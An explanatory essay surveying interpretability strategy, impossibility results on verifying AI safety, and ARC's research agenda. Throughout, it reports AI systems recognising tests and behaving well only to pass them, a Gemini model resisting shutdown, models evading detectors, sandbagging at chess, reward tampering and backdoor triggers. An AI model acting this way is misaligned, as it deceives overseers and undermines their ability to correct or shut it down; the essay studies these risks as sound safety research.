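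The announcement's main example came from Anthropic, which had found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in its existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best version of the method needed only one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, used the same case to argue for the change in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

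Google DeepMind gave several reasons for the change, and they don't all apply to the same people.

Comparative advantage was one of the team's reasons for moving away from reverse-engineering. The team thinks interpretability researchers are unusually good at working with a model's internals, explaining strange behaviour in depth and testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer. Those skills are a good reason to choose auditing a suspicious model over other safety work, but a weaker reason to leave reverse-engineering, because interpretability researchers presumably have an even bigger lead over everyone else there.

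The team also urged other researchers in industry and academia to join it, but comparative advantage alone cannot justify that. If DeepMind should leave because it has unusually good alternatives, groups without those alternatives have more reason to stay. The team acknowledged that working at Google gives it frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power, but said it had largely left these out of its argument. Those resources are what would make its comparative advantage different from a university's.

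The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, partly because it sees enough chance of AGI arriving in two to five years to especially value work that would be useful by then. But it says it would still want quick feedback if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks research moves faster when researchers can regularly check whether they are right. If that is true, quick feedback matters even to readers with long timelines, who can ignore the urgency.

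Of the reasons given, disappointing progress is the most informative about the problem itself. The team listed several obstacles. Networks pack many concepts into overlapping patterns of activity, sometimes spread across layers. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which hides what the disabled part was doing. The team could not rule out that reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment, but these obstacles should worry anyone who attempts it.

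The team's own choices may have caused some of the disappointment. It wrote that it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by trying to improve the trade-off between how accurately SAEs reconstruct a network's activity and how few features they use. It now thinks it would have learned much faster from proxy tasks, so that year may not be a fair test of how quickly the work can go.

The alternatives had also improved. AI models now cheat on tasks, recognise tests and occasionally resist being shut down, so researchers can study problems that were hypothetical a few years ago. The team thought the apparent value of this work was the strongest argument for the change. In the numerical model, C had risen for anyone with the skills and access to study these AI models.

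The team called for others to follow because it expected the next interpretability researcher to do more good with proxy tasks. It thought curiosity-driven work was over-represented and that researchers chose it for its appeal. But it said full reverse-engineering need not stop, and described it as "one bet among several". The team also found it "pretty hard to tell" whether reverse-engineering was overcrowded. Many people do curiosity-driven research on neural networks, but only some of them are trying to understand a whole network.

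That gap in the argument is important because, in the chemists' example, the advice to switch is right if 90 people use X-rays and wrong if 40 do. One commenter, a longtime sceptic of interpretability, thought "genius worship" had kept the approach dominant. If so, the field lacks Kitcher's safety valve, which is that a prize loses value as more people share it. An approach that attracts people because admired researchers use it could instead become more attractive as more people join.

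Another commenter, whom other readers addressed as Richard, argued that thinking about comparative advantage and benefits within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Someone replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from less grand approaches.

If most progress is incremental, most researchers should probably do incremental work, but if everybody reasons this way, nobody will work on the long shots. The team more or less accepted this, saying that ideally some fraction of the field should pursue curiosity-driven research, though its own members disagreed about how much priority to give it.

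### The case for full reverse-engineering

Within days, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion.

Gao compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, which can mislead. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. A similar view inside a model could matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if the model were only pretending to be aligned.

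The other argument was that AGI will probably be very different from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Gao thought that many pragmatic methods would definitely fail at some point, and that their users were just hoping they would last long enough.

DeepMind worried mainly that researchers who lack a concrete task can easily fool themselves. Gao replied that reverse-engineering already has good ways to measure progress. For example, researchers can replace part of a network with their explanation of it and see whether the network still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests so far, so the field can progress by passing harder and harder ones. But the field had to start rewarding rigour, since nobody wants to publish a result that looks no more impressive than an older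 one, even if it has passed a stricter test.

This doesn't quite answer DeepMind's objection, because these metrics measure the quality of an explanation, and DeepMind wanted evidence that explanations are useful. A method could score well for years without helping anyone make a model safer.

Gao's best evidence was a project at OpenAI. In 2022, researchers had explained a simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit, the part of a network that does a particular job. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, and each head had 64 channels. Gao said the OpenAI team could now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

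In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the models' connections to be zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest ones. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability.

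The researchers worked out three circuits in detail, and each took roughly one researcher-day. They chose those three because they looked simple. The circuit for quotation marks needed only 12 components and 9 connections. Another circuit detected whether a list was nested inside a second list by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close its brackets wrongly. Long lists did cause this error, both in the model they studied and in ordinary models of similar ability.

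The bracket experiment would satisfy part of DeepMind's demand, since DeepMind said in its announcement that a proxy task can be as simple as a prediction that might turn out to be false. But the experiment is still far from a prediction about whether a model is deceiving anyone.

Gao conceded that explaining a model built to be easy to explain isn't the same as explaining an existing one, and the team had only preliminary results on existing models. The team also reported struggling to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections. Sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones because they are so inefficient to train. A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, gives the main aim as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which might help people develop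 a general theory of cognition.

How promising an agenda looks depends on how long people are prepared to wait. One commenter on Gao's essay suggested that a "promising" agenda is one that "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour". Such an agenda may look very limited today. The commenter also thought that pragmatic methods can achieve less at best, because developers who use a detector to correct a model may train the model to evade the detector.

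DeepMind also uses a horizon of about ten years, but it wants regular evidence along the way that the work is useful, while the commenter would wait longer for it. The commenter's standard is fairer to slow research, including ARC's attempt to explain networks mathematically, but it is also much harder to fail, because almost any agenda could produce something useful after ten years with a lot of help from AI. To be useful to a funder, the standard needs to include intermediate results whose absence would count against the agenda. Gao's increasingly strict tests might provide some of these.

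Even critics wanted some of this work to continue. One commenter thought humans could never fully understand a network, but still wanted most of the agendas Gao described in the field's portfolio. Another was pleased that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches. The two companies had, without anyone planning it, divided the work roughly as Kitcher recommends.

### How the two approaches fared in 2026

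Google used DeepMind's pragmatic work in its products. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the interpretability team worked on probes and helped put safeguards against misuse into production. The SAE study had suggested this use, since its linear probes took little compute and worked surprisingly well. The team also investigated AI agents that help safety researchers identify how a new technique has changed a model's behaviour, and several alignment projects have used them.

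Some of the new work produced understanding as well as tools. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traced most of the Gemini models' safety-relevant properties to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The team had expected later stages, such as reinforcement learning, to matter more, and warned that the result might not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

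The change of direction has worked by the team's own standards. This is fairly weak evidence that the team was right to change, because people who choose problems on which they can measure progress will usually have some to report. It is harder to tell whether these methods will still work on much more capable models.

Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the team's simplest methods, and it may already be getting less dependable. The team started with it when investigating why a Gemini model had resisted being shut down, and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. Clearer instructions fixed the problem, and the team needed no interpretability tools. But this method works only if a model writes down the reasoning that matters. In a post written in a personal capacity, Nanda reported that OpenAI's Astra could do 7.2 consecutive steps of arithmetic without writing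 anything, compared with 4.1 for the next best model. Shah and Farquhar say a key goal of their interpretability work is to prepare for models whose reasoning people cannot read. Understanding a model's internals, by whatever approach, becomes more valuable as the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

The ambitious approach also advanced when Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart a language model that wasn't built to be interpretable. They split the numbers the model learned in training into many small pieces, so that only a few mattered for any particular input. To check that the other pieces were irrelevant, their method searched for the combination of removals that would do the most damage, and trained the pieces so that the model's output survived even that.

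Earlier versions of this method had worked only on toy models or on a single layer of a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most of the pieces had roles people could understand. They also used what they had learned to rewrite by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. This was only a proof of concept, but the task had a visible result, so it met the kind of standard DeepMind had set for ambitious work.

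The model had 67 million parameters and four layers, which is tiny compared with any model AI companies sell. DeepMind's team is wary of research on such small models because their quirks may not carry over to large ones. The team's verdict still looks reasonable for someone who wants results on frontier models within two or three years. However, moving from toy models to a small but complete language model is about as much progress as someone prepared to wait ten years should have hoped for.

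Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small, changing set of unspoken words inside a model that name the concepts it is currently reasoning with. The researchers began by looking for internal states that a model can put into words, and were surprised to find that these states also had other properties that scientists associate with conscious access in people, such as being available for deliberate reasoning. The research was exploratory but didn't try to explain the whole network, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, cautions that the words the method recovers are at best a useful approximation to what the model is thinking.

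By November, Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind had modified the technique to give clearer readings from a network's earlier layers. They had also published WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that tests how well different tools can read the workspace. DeepMind was supplying a task for a discovery that another company had made by exploring without one, and both companies would have contributed less if they had followed the same advice.

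Shah and Farquhar believe that their team's change of strategy significantly influenced interpretability research outside Google, though they may overestimate their own influence. If they are right, fewer people may now be trying to reverse-engineer whole networks than when the team advised additional researchers to do something else. That advice depended from the start on how many people were doing this work, so a student choosing between the two approaches at the end of 2026, a year after the advice was given, should check how many still are before following it.

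## The verdict that the problem cannot be solved

Critics who judge a problem intractable reject an assumption behind advice about how many people an agenda should have, which is that the agenda could succeed. In the numerical model, they are claiming that q, the probability that a group's method can solve the problem as posed, is close to zero.

But people call a problem intractable for at least five different reasons, and not all of them imply a low q.

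| What "intractable" can mean | What would establish it | What other researchers should do |
|---|---|---|
| No solution exists | A proof whose assumptions match the real problem | Stop, or pose a weaker problem |
| One method cannot work | A proof that covers every version of the method | Change method |
| Researchers assume the problem is hard | Nothing yet, though long failure makes it plausible | Try to prove or refute the assumption |
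| The goal is too unclear to meet | Disagreement about what would count as success | Restate the goal |
| The problem is beyond the people working on it | More able people, or different ones, getting much further | Change who works on it |

### A theorem about checking programs

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one and decides whether it may run. A safe program is one that never performs a certain forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper wants a rulebook that approves every safe program and no unsafe one. Pérez-Acle proves that no such rulebook exists, given four assumptions:

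- The assistant can write any program, in a language that can express every computation.
- Nothing limits how long a program runs or how much memory it uses.
- The rule concerns what a program visibly does, not how its code is written.
- Every approval must come with finite evidence that a computer can check in a finite time.

The gatekeeper can eventually catch every unsafe program by running it until it opens the safe. Safe programs are harder to identify, because a program that has behaved well for a million steps may still open the safe on the next.

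The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no method can predict, for every computation, whether it will ever finish. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it privately and opens the safe only if it finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so a rulebook that approved every safe program would identify every computation that runs forever. Running the other computations would identify the ones that finish, so the two methods together would make the prediction that Turing proved impossible.

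Even a very short program can be hard to certify. For example, a program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. Certifying that this program never opens the safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote.

Adding rules doesn't solve the problem. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own approval and opens the safe if the search succeeds. Approval would make this program unsafe, so the rulebook never approves it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but unapproved. This program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code.

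### Why a worst-case theorem may not bind real systems

No method can certify every safe program that could ever be written, but few developers need one that does. A verifier can refuse any program it can't prove safe, though it will then reject some harmless ones. Linux uses a verifier like this for eBPF programs, which extend the core of the operating system.

Developers can also restrict the systems they build. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) consider a "judge" function that approves or rejects each output of an AI system. They prove that no program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether the judge would approve all of its outputs. The proof requires only that the judge sometimes approves and sometimes rejects. But it applies to arbitrary systems. An ordinary feed-forward network always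 finishes, because it passes its input once through a fixed series of layers. If its inputs are L bits long, a checker could try all 2^L of them.

Checking a finite system on every input is possible only in principle. A 40-character message takes 320 bits, which allows more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) likewise states that checking a fixed, finite system is decidable but would, in the worst case, take far too much computing. A problem can therefore fall outside an impossibility theorem and still be unsolvable in practice.

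Melo and colleagues propose a simpler solution, which is to run the judge on every output and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees approved outputs without requiring anyone to understand the network, as long as the network and the judge always finish running. But someone still has to write a judge that recognises bad outputs, which is a large part of the alignment problem. The guarantee also weakens when developers run a model in a loop, as they do with AI agents, because the loop may never end without a limit on the number of steps.

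A time limit makes Pérez-Acle's problem decidable too, since the gatekeeper can run each program until the time is up. Reading the code can't reliably save time, though. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that is right about every program must spend nearly the whole time limit on that program. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) has a similar theorem about AI systems that never make false claims and that people trust to be accurate. For every such system and time limit, it describes a program that a person can prove, in a few lines, will not finish in time. The system has to answer "don't know" about that program unless it spends almost the whole limit on the question.

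These programs are very unusual. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, a test that ran each one for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that the impossibility results are about worst cases and don't cover every restricted system, but argues that anyone who wants a general guarantee has to care about worst cases, and that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in ten million requests and handles a billion requests a day will fail about a hundred times a day.

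A stronger reason for caution about the random programs is that a misaligned AI that understood the gatekeeper might deliberately write the kind of program that defeats it. Pérez-Acle's simulations are therefore some evidence about accidents but very little about deception. Even against a deceptive system, the theorem allows developers to refuse whatever they can't certify, or to let programs run and block the forbidden operation when one attempts it. But developers may not be able to specify the operation they want to forbid, because a computer can detect an attempt to delete a file much more easily than an attempt to mislead somebody.

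### A proof against one method

An impossibility proof may rule out a method but leave the problem open. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies corrigibility, which means, roughly, that an AI system lets people correct it or turn it off. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the off switch, doesn't try to get the switch pressed, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise does its job.

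Nayebi considers agents that maximise the total of a single reward over time, in environments with three features: the agent gets no reward after shutdown, it can tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the best genuine reward, and some states that people regard as catastrophic still give a positive reward. Nayebi proves that no single reward can make an agent meet all five conditions in every environment of this kind. Roughly, this is because the agent gets more reward by staying on and tampering.

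Researchers who hoped to get corrigibility from such a reward should change method, as Nayebi did. Nayebi's replacement scores an agent separately on five things: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights put deference first and the task last. In a one-round game, an agent scored this way does best by waiting for human approval.

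The change of method achieved less than it might seem. The agent still maximises one number, the weighted total of the five scores. It behaves differently largely because the penalty for acting without approval now exceeds the reward from any task, so catastrophic states are no longer always to its advantage. The one-round game also gives the agent no way to tamper with its reward. The original impossibility therefore depended at least as much on what was rewarded as on there being only one reward, and "a single reward can't produce corrigibility" is a misleading summary of it.

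### A hardness assumption that turned out to be false

Computer scientists often rely on unproven assumptions about how hard certain problems are. One was that no algorithm could solve 3SUM in time that grows as n to a power below 2. Another, the APSP hypothesis, concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Textbook methods take time proportional to n³ for a network of n points, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent.

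Assumptions like these influence which improvements people look for. In *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026) studied a version of 3SUM in which a program can examine the numbers in advance. Their method spent about n² time on this preparation, which they called "likely necessary" if the 3SUM hypothesis was true. The inference was sensible and properly qualified. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a co-author, helped refute the hypothesis within months.

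The evidence for both hypotheses had looked good. People had tried for decades to find much faster algorithms, and theorists had used reductions to show that many other problems, including finding the second-shortest route between two points, were equivalent to APSP. Failure on so many problems seemed like a lot of evidence, but the equivalences also meant that one good idea would be enough to speed up the whole group. Such an idea was found in October 2026.

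Algorithms that learn about a list of n numbers only by testing combinations of three need about n² tests to solve 3SUM. But researchers had already found that about n × (log n)² tests are enough if each test can involve six numbers. For a million numbers, this cuts the count from around a trillion to a few hundred million. The count excludes the work of choosing the tests, so the result wasn't a fast algorithm, but it suggested that the lower bound reflected the type of test more than the difficulty of 3SUM. The algorithm that Alman and Vassilevska Williams presented avoids such tests by converting the problem into counting triangles in a network.

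In practice, very little changed. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Even if each step of the new algorithms took no longer than a step of the old ones, the running time would halve only for a 3SUM list of about 10^376 numbers or an APSP network of about 10^602 points. The new steps take far longer, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the algorithms as potentially impractical. Programmers who assumed that they couldn't do much better than n² had still planned correctly, even though the assumption was wrong in theory.

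The refutation also removed the reason for thinking some other problems were hard. Theorists had shown, for instance, that a much faster way to find three points on a line would give a much faster way to solve 3SUM. That proof doesn't work in reverse, so the new result doesn't provide a faster way to find the points, but it makes looking for one worthwhile again.

Hardness assumptions can still be useful. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a similar assumption about checking whether a logical formula can be true, is unaffected. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that 3SUM and APSP had long looked easier in certain ways. For example, someone who knows the answer to a 3SUM problem can prove it to a checker in much less than n² time, whether the answer is yes or no. Nobody knows how to do this for logical formulas when the answer is no. So an alignment group that relies on a hardness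 assumption should look for similar signs of weakness and say whether a small exception to the assumption would change its plans.

### Goals too unclear to meet

Großmann thinks that alignment is badly defined. People's values conflict and change, and AI may help to change them. In Großmann's hypothetical example, an AI system invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its behaviour might well have counted as aligned by the standards of the time. But if Transformers later caused severe harm, anyone who judged the system by its consequences would have to call it misaligned. Großmann recommends settling what counts as aligned before judging the system.

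The difficulty of settling what humanity values is a good reason to restate an alignment goal, but not to stop all work on it. Researchers can, for example, test whether a model obeys a shutdown command without settling that question first.

Fully understanding a neural network is a narrower goal with a similar difficulty. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao admitted that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding and that it might not be possible. A commenter went further and asked what the goal could mean.

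It might mean that someone can answer any question about the AI without passing the question to another system. The commenter thought this was unattainable because the world is extremely detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and a human mind can't hold it all. Reading a network's trillion numbers at one per second would take a person about 32,000 years.

Perhaps the person could instead take as long as they liked over each question and look up only the relevant parts. The commenter replied that the person would still need all the detail, to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network made their answer wrong. For example, an explanation of how a model gives medical advice might be correct for every case anyone had examined and still fail if another part of the network controlled the output whenever a certain phrase appeared.

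The remaining option is to give up on certainty and look for arguments much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but was discouraged to see that some components of a network compensate for one another and others work against the answer the rest of the network is producing. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call such a modest goal "ambitious".

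The argument is convincing about what a person can memorise, but less so about what a person can understand. Biologists know how cells copy DNA without memorising every letter of a genome. Potts (2025) makes a similar comparison in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* and says that networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them. Still, alignment researchers may have to guarantee that nothing in a network will surprise them, which biologists rarely have to do for a cell.

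People can also rule out hidden structure without keeping every detail in mind, if a computer does the search and they understand why the search is reliable. The commenter excluded this option by requiring the person to answer without delegating. So the argument shows that an unaided person can't fully understand a large network, but not that safety requires anyone to do so.

Several weaker goals survive the argument:

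- **Understanding a small model.** Gao hoped for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, which could teach researchers how to make GPT-2 interpretable.
- **Explaining a model's behaviour on one kind of data.** Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether every small region of the data might have its own good explanation even if no explanation covers them all.
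- **Improving the odds of catching a misaligned model.** *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* recommends combining every available monitoring tool and accepting that high reliability may be out of reach.

How much a combination of tools helps depends on whether the tools fail on the same models. If behavioural tests and an interpretability tool each miss 30% of deceptive models, together they miss 9% when their failures are unrelated and 30% when they miss the same models. An interpretability tool that is no better than existing tests can therefore be valuable if it makes different mistakes. Building such a tool is a much more modest goal than full understanding, but a group can tell whether it is getting closer.

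### A problem beyond the people working on it

According to a footnote in MIRI's January 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky think present-day humans should not attempt alignment. They would prefer that humanity first enhance human intelligence, perhaps by "uploading" people's minds to computers, and then let the smarter humans work out alignment.

This is very different from calling alignment impossible. MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. In the numerical model, q could be high while F, the chance of finding the solution by the deadline, is close to zero for every group of people alive today. A later deadline would help only if somebody more capable took over the work.

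MIRI also thinks officials would find enhancement easier to oversee than AGI because the risks are much lower and the signs of success are clearer.

To show that ability is the obstacle, someone would need evidence that abler people get much further. One commenter on the update estimated that few people have tried an original approach, and if so, that evidence is hard to get. The commenter compared the field to physicists looking for the ether, and thought nobody had ruled out success by unenhanced humans. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré were intelligent enough to have many of the ideas behind special relativity, but the commenter said that neither took the final step, even after Einstein had published it, because they were too committed to older notions of space and time. If alignment is similar, it needs people who start from different assumptions, and they are much easier to find than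 enhanced humans.

AI is another possible source of better researchers. Claude found the 3SUM algorithm after two leading experts had tried similar approaches and failed, so a problem that particular people fail to solve can still be solvable. But the more an AI system surpasses people at alignment research, the harder it is for them to check its work. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* lists as one option the compromise of relying on AI systems that are not yet superintelligent to do the research.

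Enhancement would probably be slow. Even if scientists already knew how to enhance a child at birth, one born in 2027 would be unlikely to finish a doctorate before about 2050. The plan therefore makes sense mainly alongside the halt that MIRI now campaigns for. Readers who share Soares and Yudkowsky's view of human ability have a reason to work on the halt or on enhancement, but other readers learn very little about alignment from their verdict.

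### What failed attempts can show

Groups that call a problem intractable usually base that judgment on failed attempts rather than a proof. These failures are stronger evidence when the attempts differed more from one another.

Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a solution exists. Fifteen people look for it, each with a 10% chance of finding it if it exists. If their attempts are independent and all fail, the chance that a solution exists drops to about 17%.

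Now suppose that all fifteen share an assumption that has an even chance of being wrong, and that anyone who makes it will fail if it is. The same fifteen failures then reduce the chance that the problem can be solved only to 38%. Even a thousand more failures under that assumption couldn't reduce it below 33%, because everyone would fail whether the problem was impossible or the assumption was wrong. One serious attempt without the assumption could be more informative than those thousand failures.

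Potts has seen enough fields recover after being called dead ends to be wary of dismissing any. Researchers once mocked neural networks, and reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until about 2022. These examples show that a poor reputation doesn't prove that a field is a dead end, but they don't show how often such fields recover, because people remember the ones that did.

A record of failures becomes much more useful when the group can explain them. If ten attempts fail at the same step, the group can try to prove that every attempt of that kind must fail there. A proof would save other people from repeating the work. The lower bound for three-number tests was useful in this way, since it ruled out one kind of faster 3SUM algorithm. If the proof fails, the place where it fails may suggest an untried method.

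## One agenda judged by people who left and returned

David Matolcsi and Paul Christiano have both worked at ARC, and they disagree about whether its agenda can succeed. Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher there from October 2023 to January 2025 and left after becoming very sceptical. Christiano founded ARC, left to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and returned in 2026 as executive director. Matolcsi puts the chance that ARC's full plan works at roughly zero, and Christiano puts it at about 10%. ARC changed its plan between the two judgements, so the estimates are not fully comparable.

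### What ARC is trying to build

A network can pass every test and still be dangerous if it misbehaves only in rare circumstances. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Today's tests would almost never trigger the misbehavior, but nearly every input in 2032 would. Even without such a trigger, a model that misbehaves on one in ten million inputs has a 90% chance of passing a test of a million random inputs.

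ARC wants to calculate the risk from the network's internal structure. As Winer describes it, the hoped-for process has four main steps:

1. While a developer trains a network, a program detects new structure as it forms in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
2. The program turns this structure into "advice" for an estimator, a procedure for calculating a network's average behaviour without generalising from examples.
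3. The estimator uses the advice, along with a description of the inputs the network will face, to calculate how likely the network is to cause a catastrophe.
4. The developer trains the network further to bring that probability down.

The third step needs a precise definition of a catastrophe. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) suggest building a detector from existing language models to investigate each output carefully and label it catastrophic or not. This would still work if the detector were far too slow for everyday use, because the estimator would only have to estimate how often the detector would label an output catastrophic.

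ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Winer's example is estimating the share of whole numbers below 2^30, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and 520 do. A sampler would estimate 52%. A mechanistic estimator might start by presuming that even and odd are equally likely and that the result for one number gives no information about the others. The checks then settle only those 1,000 cases, so the estimate moves from 50% to 50.000002%, which is much closer to the truth.

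That estimate depends on the even and odd results balancing about as well as coin tosses would. Winer noted in June that this was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reported a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis in November. The caution about unseen cases matters more for AI systems than for whole numbers, because training may have shaped a network to look good on exactly the inputs that people check.

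The finished explanations could be as large as the networks themselves, and people would not read them. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano described a use for an explanation of a chess-playing network that sometimes loses on purpose. An estimate of its chance of winning a particular game, based on the explanation, should be lower if the network is about to throw that game, even though no line in the explanation would reveal that it does this. Similarly, the estimated chance that investigators would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model starts trying to take over.

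ARC wants to build the explanation during training because it may be impossible afterwards. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the code except what the program does. If a network's parameters were that scrambled, studying them after training would be hopeless. But building the explanation during training makes the plan harder to adopt. Matolcsi pointed out that a company might still be adapting a base model it had trained years earlier, and ARC might then have to ask it to start from scratch.

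### The no-coincidence principle

The whole plan depends on the idea that a surprising result in a calculation has a reason, and that the reason is not much longer to state than the result. Christiano calls this idea the "no-coincidence principle", a name he credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. There are 8,169 such pairs below a million. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, and if each number had that chance independently of its neighbours, there would be only about 6,250 pairs. The true figure is higher because every prime above 2 is odd, so the number two places further on is also odd and can't be ruled out by divisibility by 2, the most common reason a number isn't prime. Allowing for this, and for the smaller effects of divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, raises the estimate to about 8,250,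 which is within 1% of the true figure.

In ARC's terms, the first estimate failed because it ignored some structure, and the fact about odd numbers was the advice that corrected it. The corrected argument also implies that twin primes never run out, which is why mathematicians came to believe this without a proof. ARC expects trained networks to be similar. If a network is far more accurate than an estimator designed for random networks predicts, some structure must be responsible, and the right advice should correct the estimate.

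### Why Matolcsi left

ARC supported Matolcsi in writing three critical posts. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) recommended them to readers who wanted to understand the objections to ARC's plans. Matolcsi admitted to never fully understanding how Christiano and another senior colleague saw the agenda, even after more than a year at ARC.

Most of the objections were that ARC was very far from having what it needed. For example, mathematicians have long used informal arguments like the one about twin primes, but nobody has created a formal language for them as people have for proofs. Matolcsi thought doing so would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and ARC had put the task on hold. Matolcsi compared ARC to a team building a bridge across the Atlantic. Some people were laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks, while others were building the road in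 New York by planning what to do with explanations that didn't exist yet. In principle, more time or better ideas could overcome these objections.

Other objections were that ARC's goal might not be possible. A language model given "Barack" will predict "Obama". The reason lies in American history, not inside the network, so any explanation of the network has to include the pairing as a brute fact about its training data. But if an explanation can include brute facts, it could also include "this model behaves well whenever people ask it to", which is what ARC needs to explain. Matolcsi didn't know how anyone would decide which brute facts to allow.

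Rewarding deeper explanations causes the opposite problem. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would usually count as better than one that listed them separately. A search for the best explanation might therefore use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the network hasn't learned, and never check for deception. ARC answered at the time that an explanation should contain only as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi doubted that this had a clear meaning.

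Another worry was explanations that refer to goals. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff want it there, without knowing how it arrived. Similarly, if an AI system is guarding a diamond and the cameras show the diamond still in place, one explanation is that the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond. That explanation fits equally well whether the AI has protected the diamond or tampered with the cameras.

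Matolcsi also had doubts about the no-coincidence principle itself. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but the people at ARC had looked for a simple reason and found none.

Matolcsi still thought the work had a decent chance of producing some neat practical technique, much as interpretability research had produced sparse autoencoders. In the numerical model, q was close to zero but B, the value of partial results, was not. The comparison shows how uncertain B can be, since Google DeepMind's team had given sparse autoencoders a lower priority less than two months earlier.

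### How ARC answers the objections now

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recognised many of these problems when Matolcsi was there. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, published in October 2024, listed brute facts and the choice of what to explain among its unsolved subproblems. It suggested that even pure calculation might turn up brute facts, such as how many pawns a queen is worth in chess.

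In 2025 ARC narrowed its goal to beating random sampling. Its main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any kind of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling with the same compute. Neyman and colleagues credited the new goal with most of ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress that year, which Neyman thought was the fastest since at least 2022.

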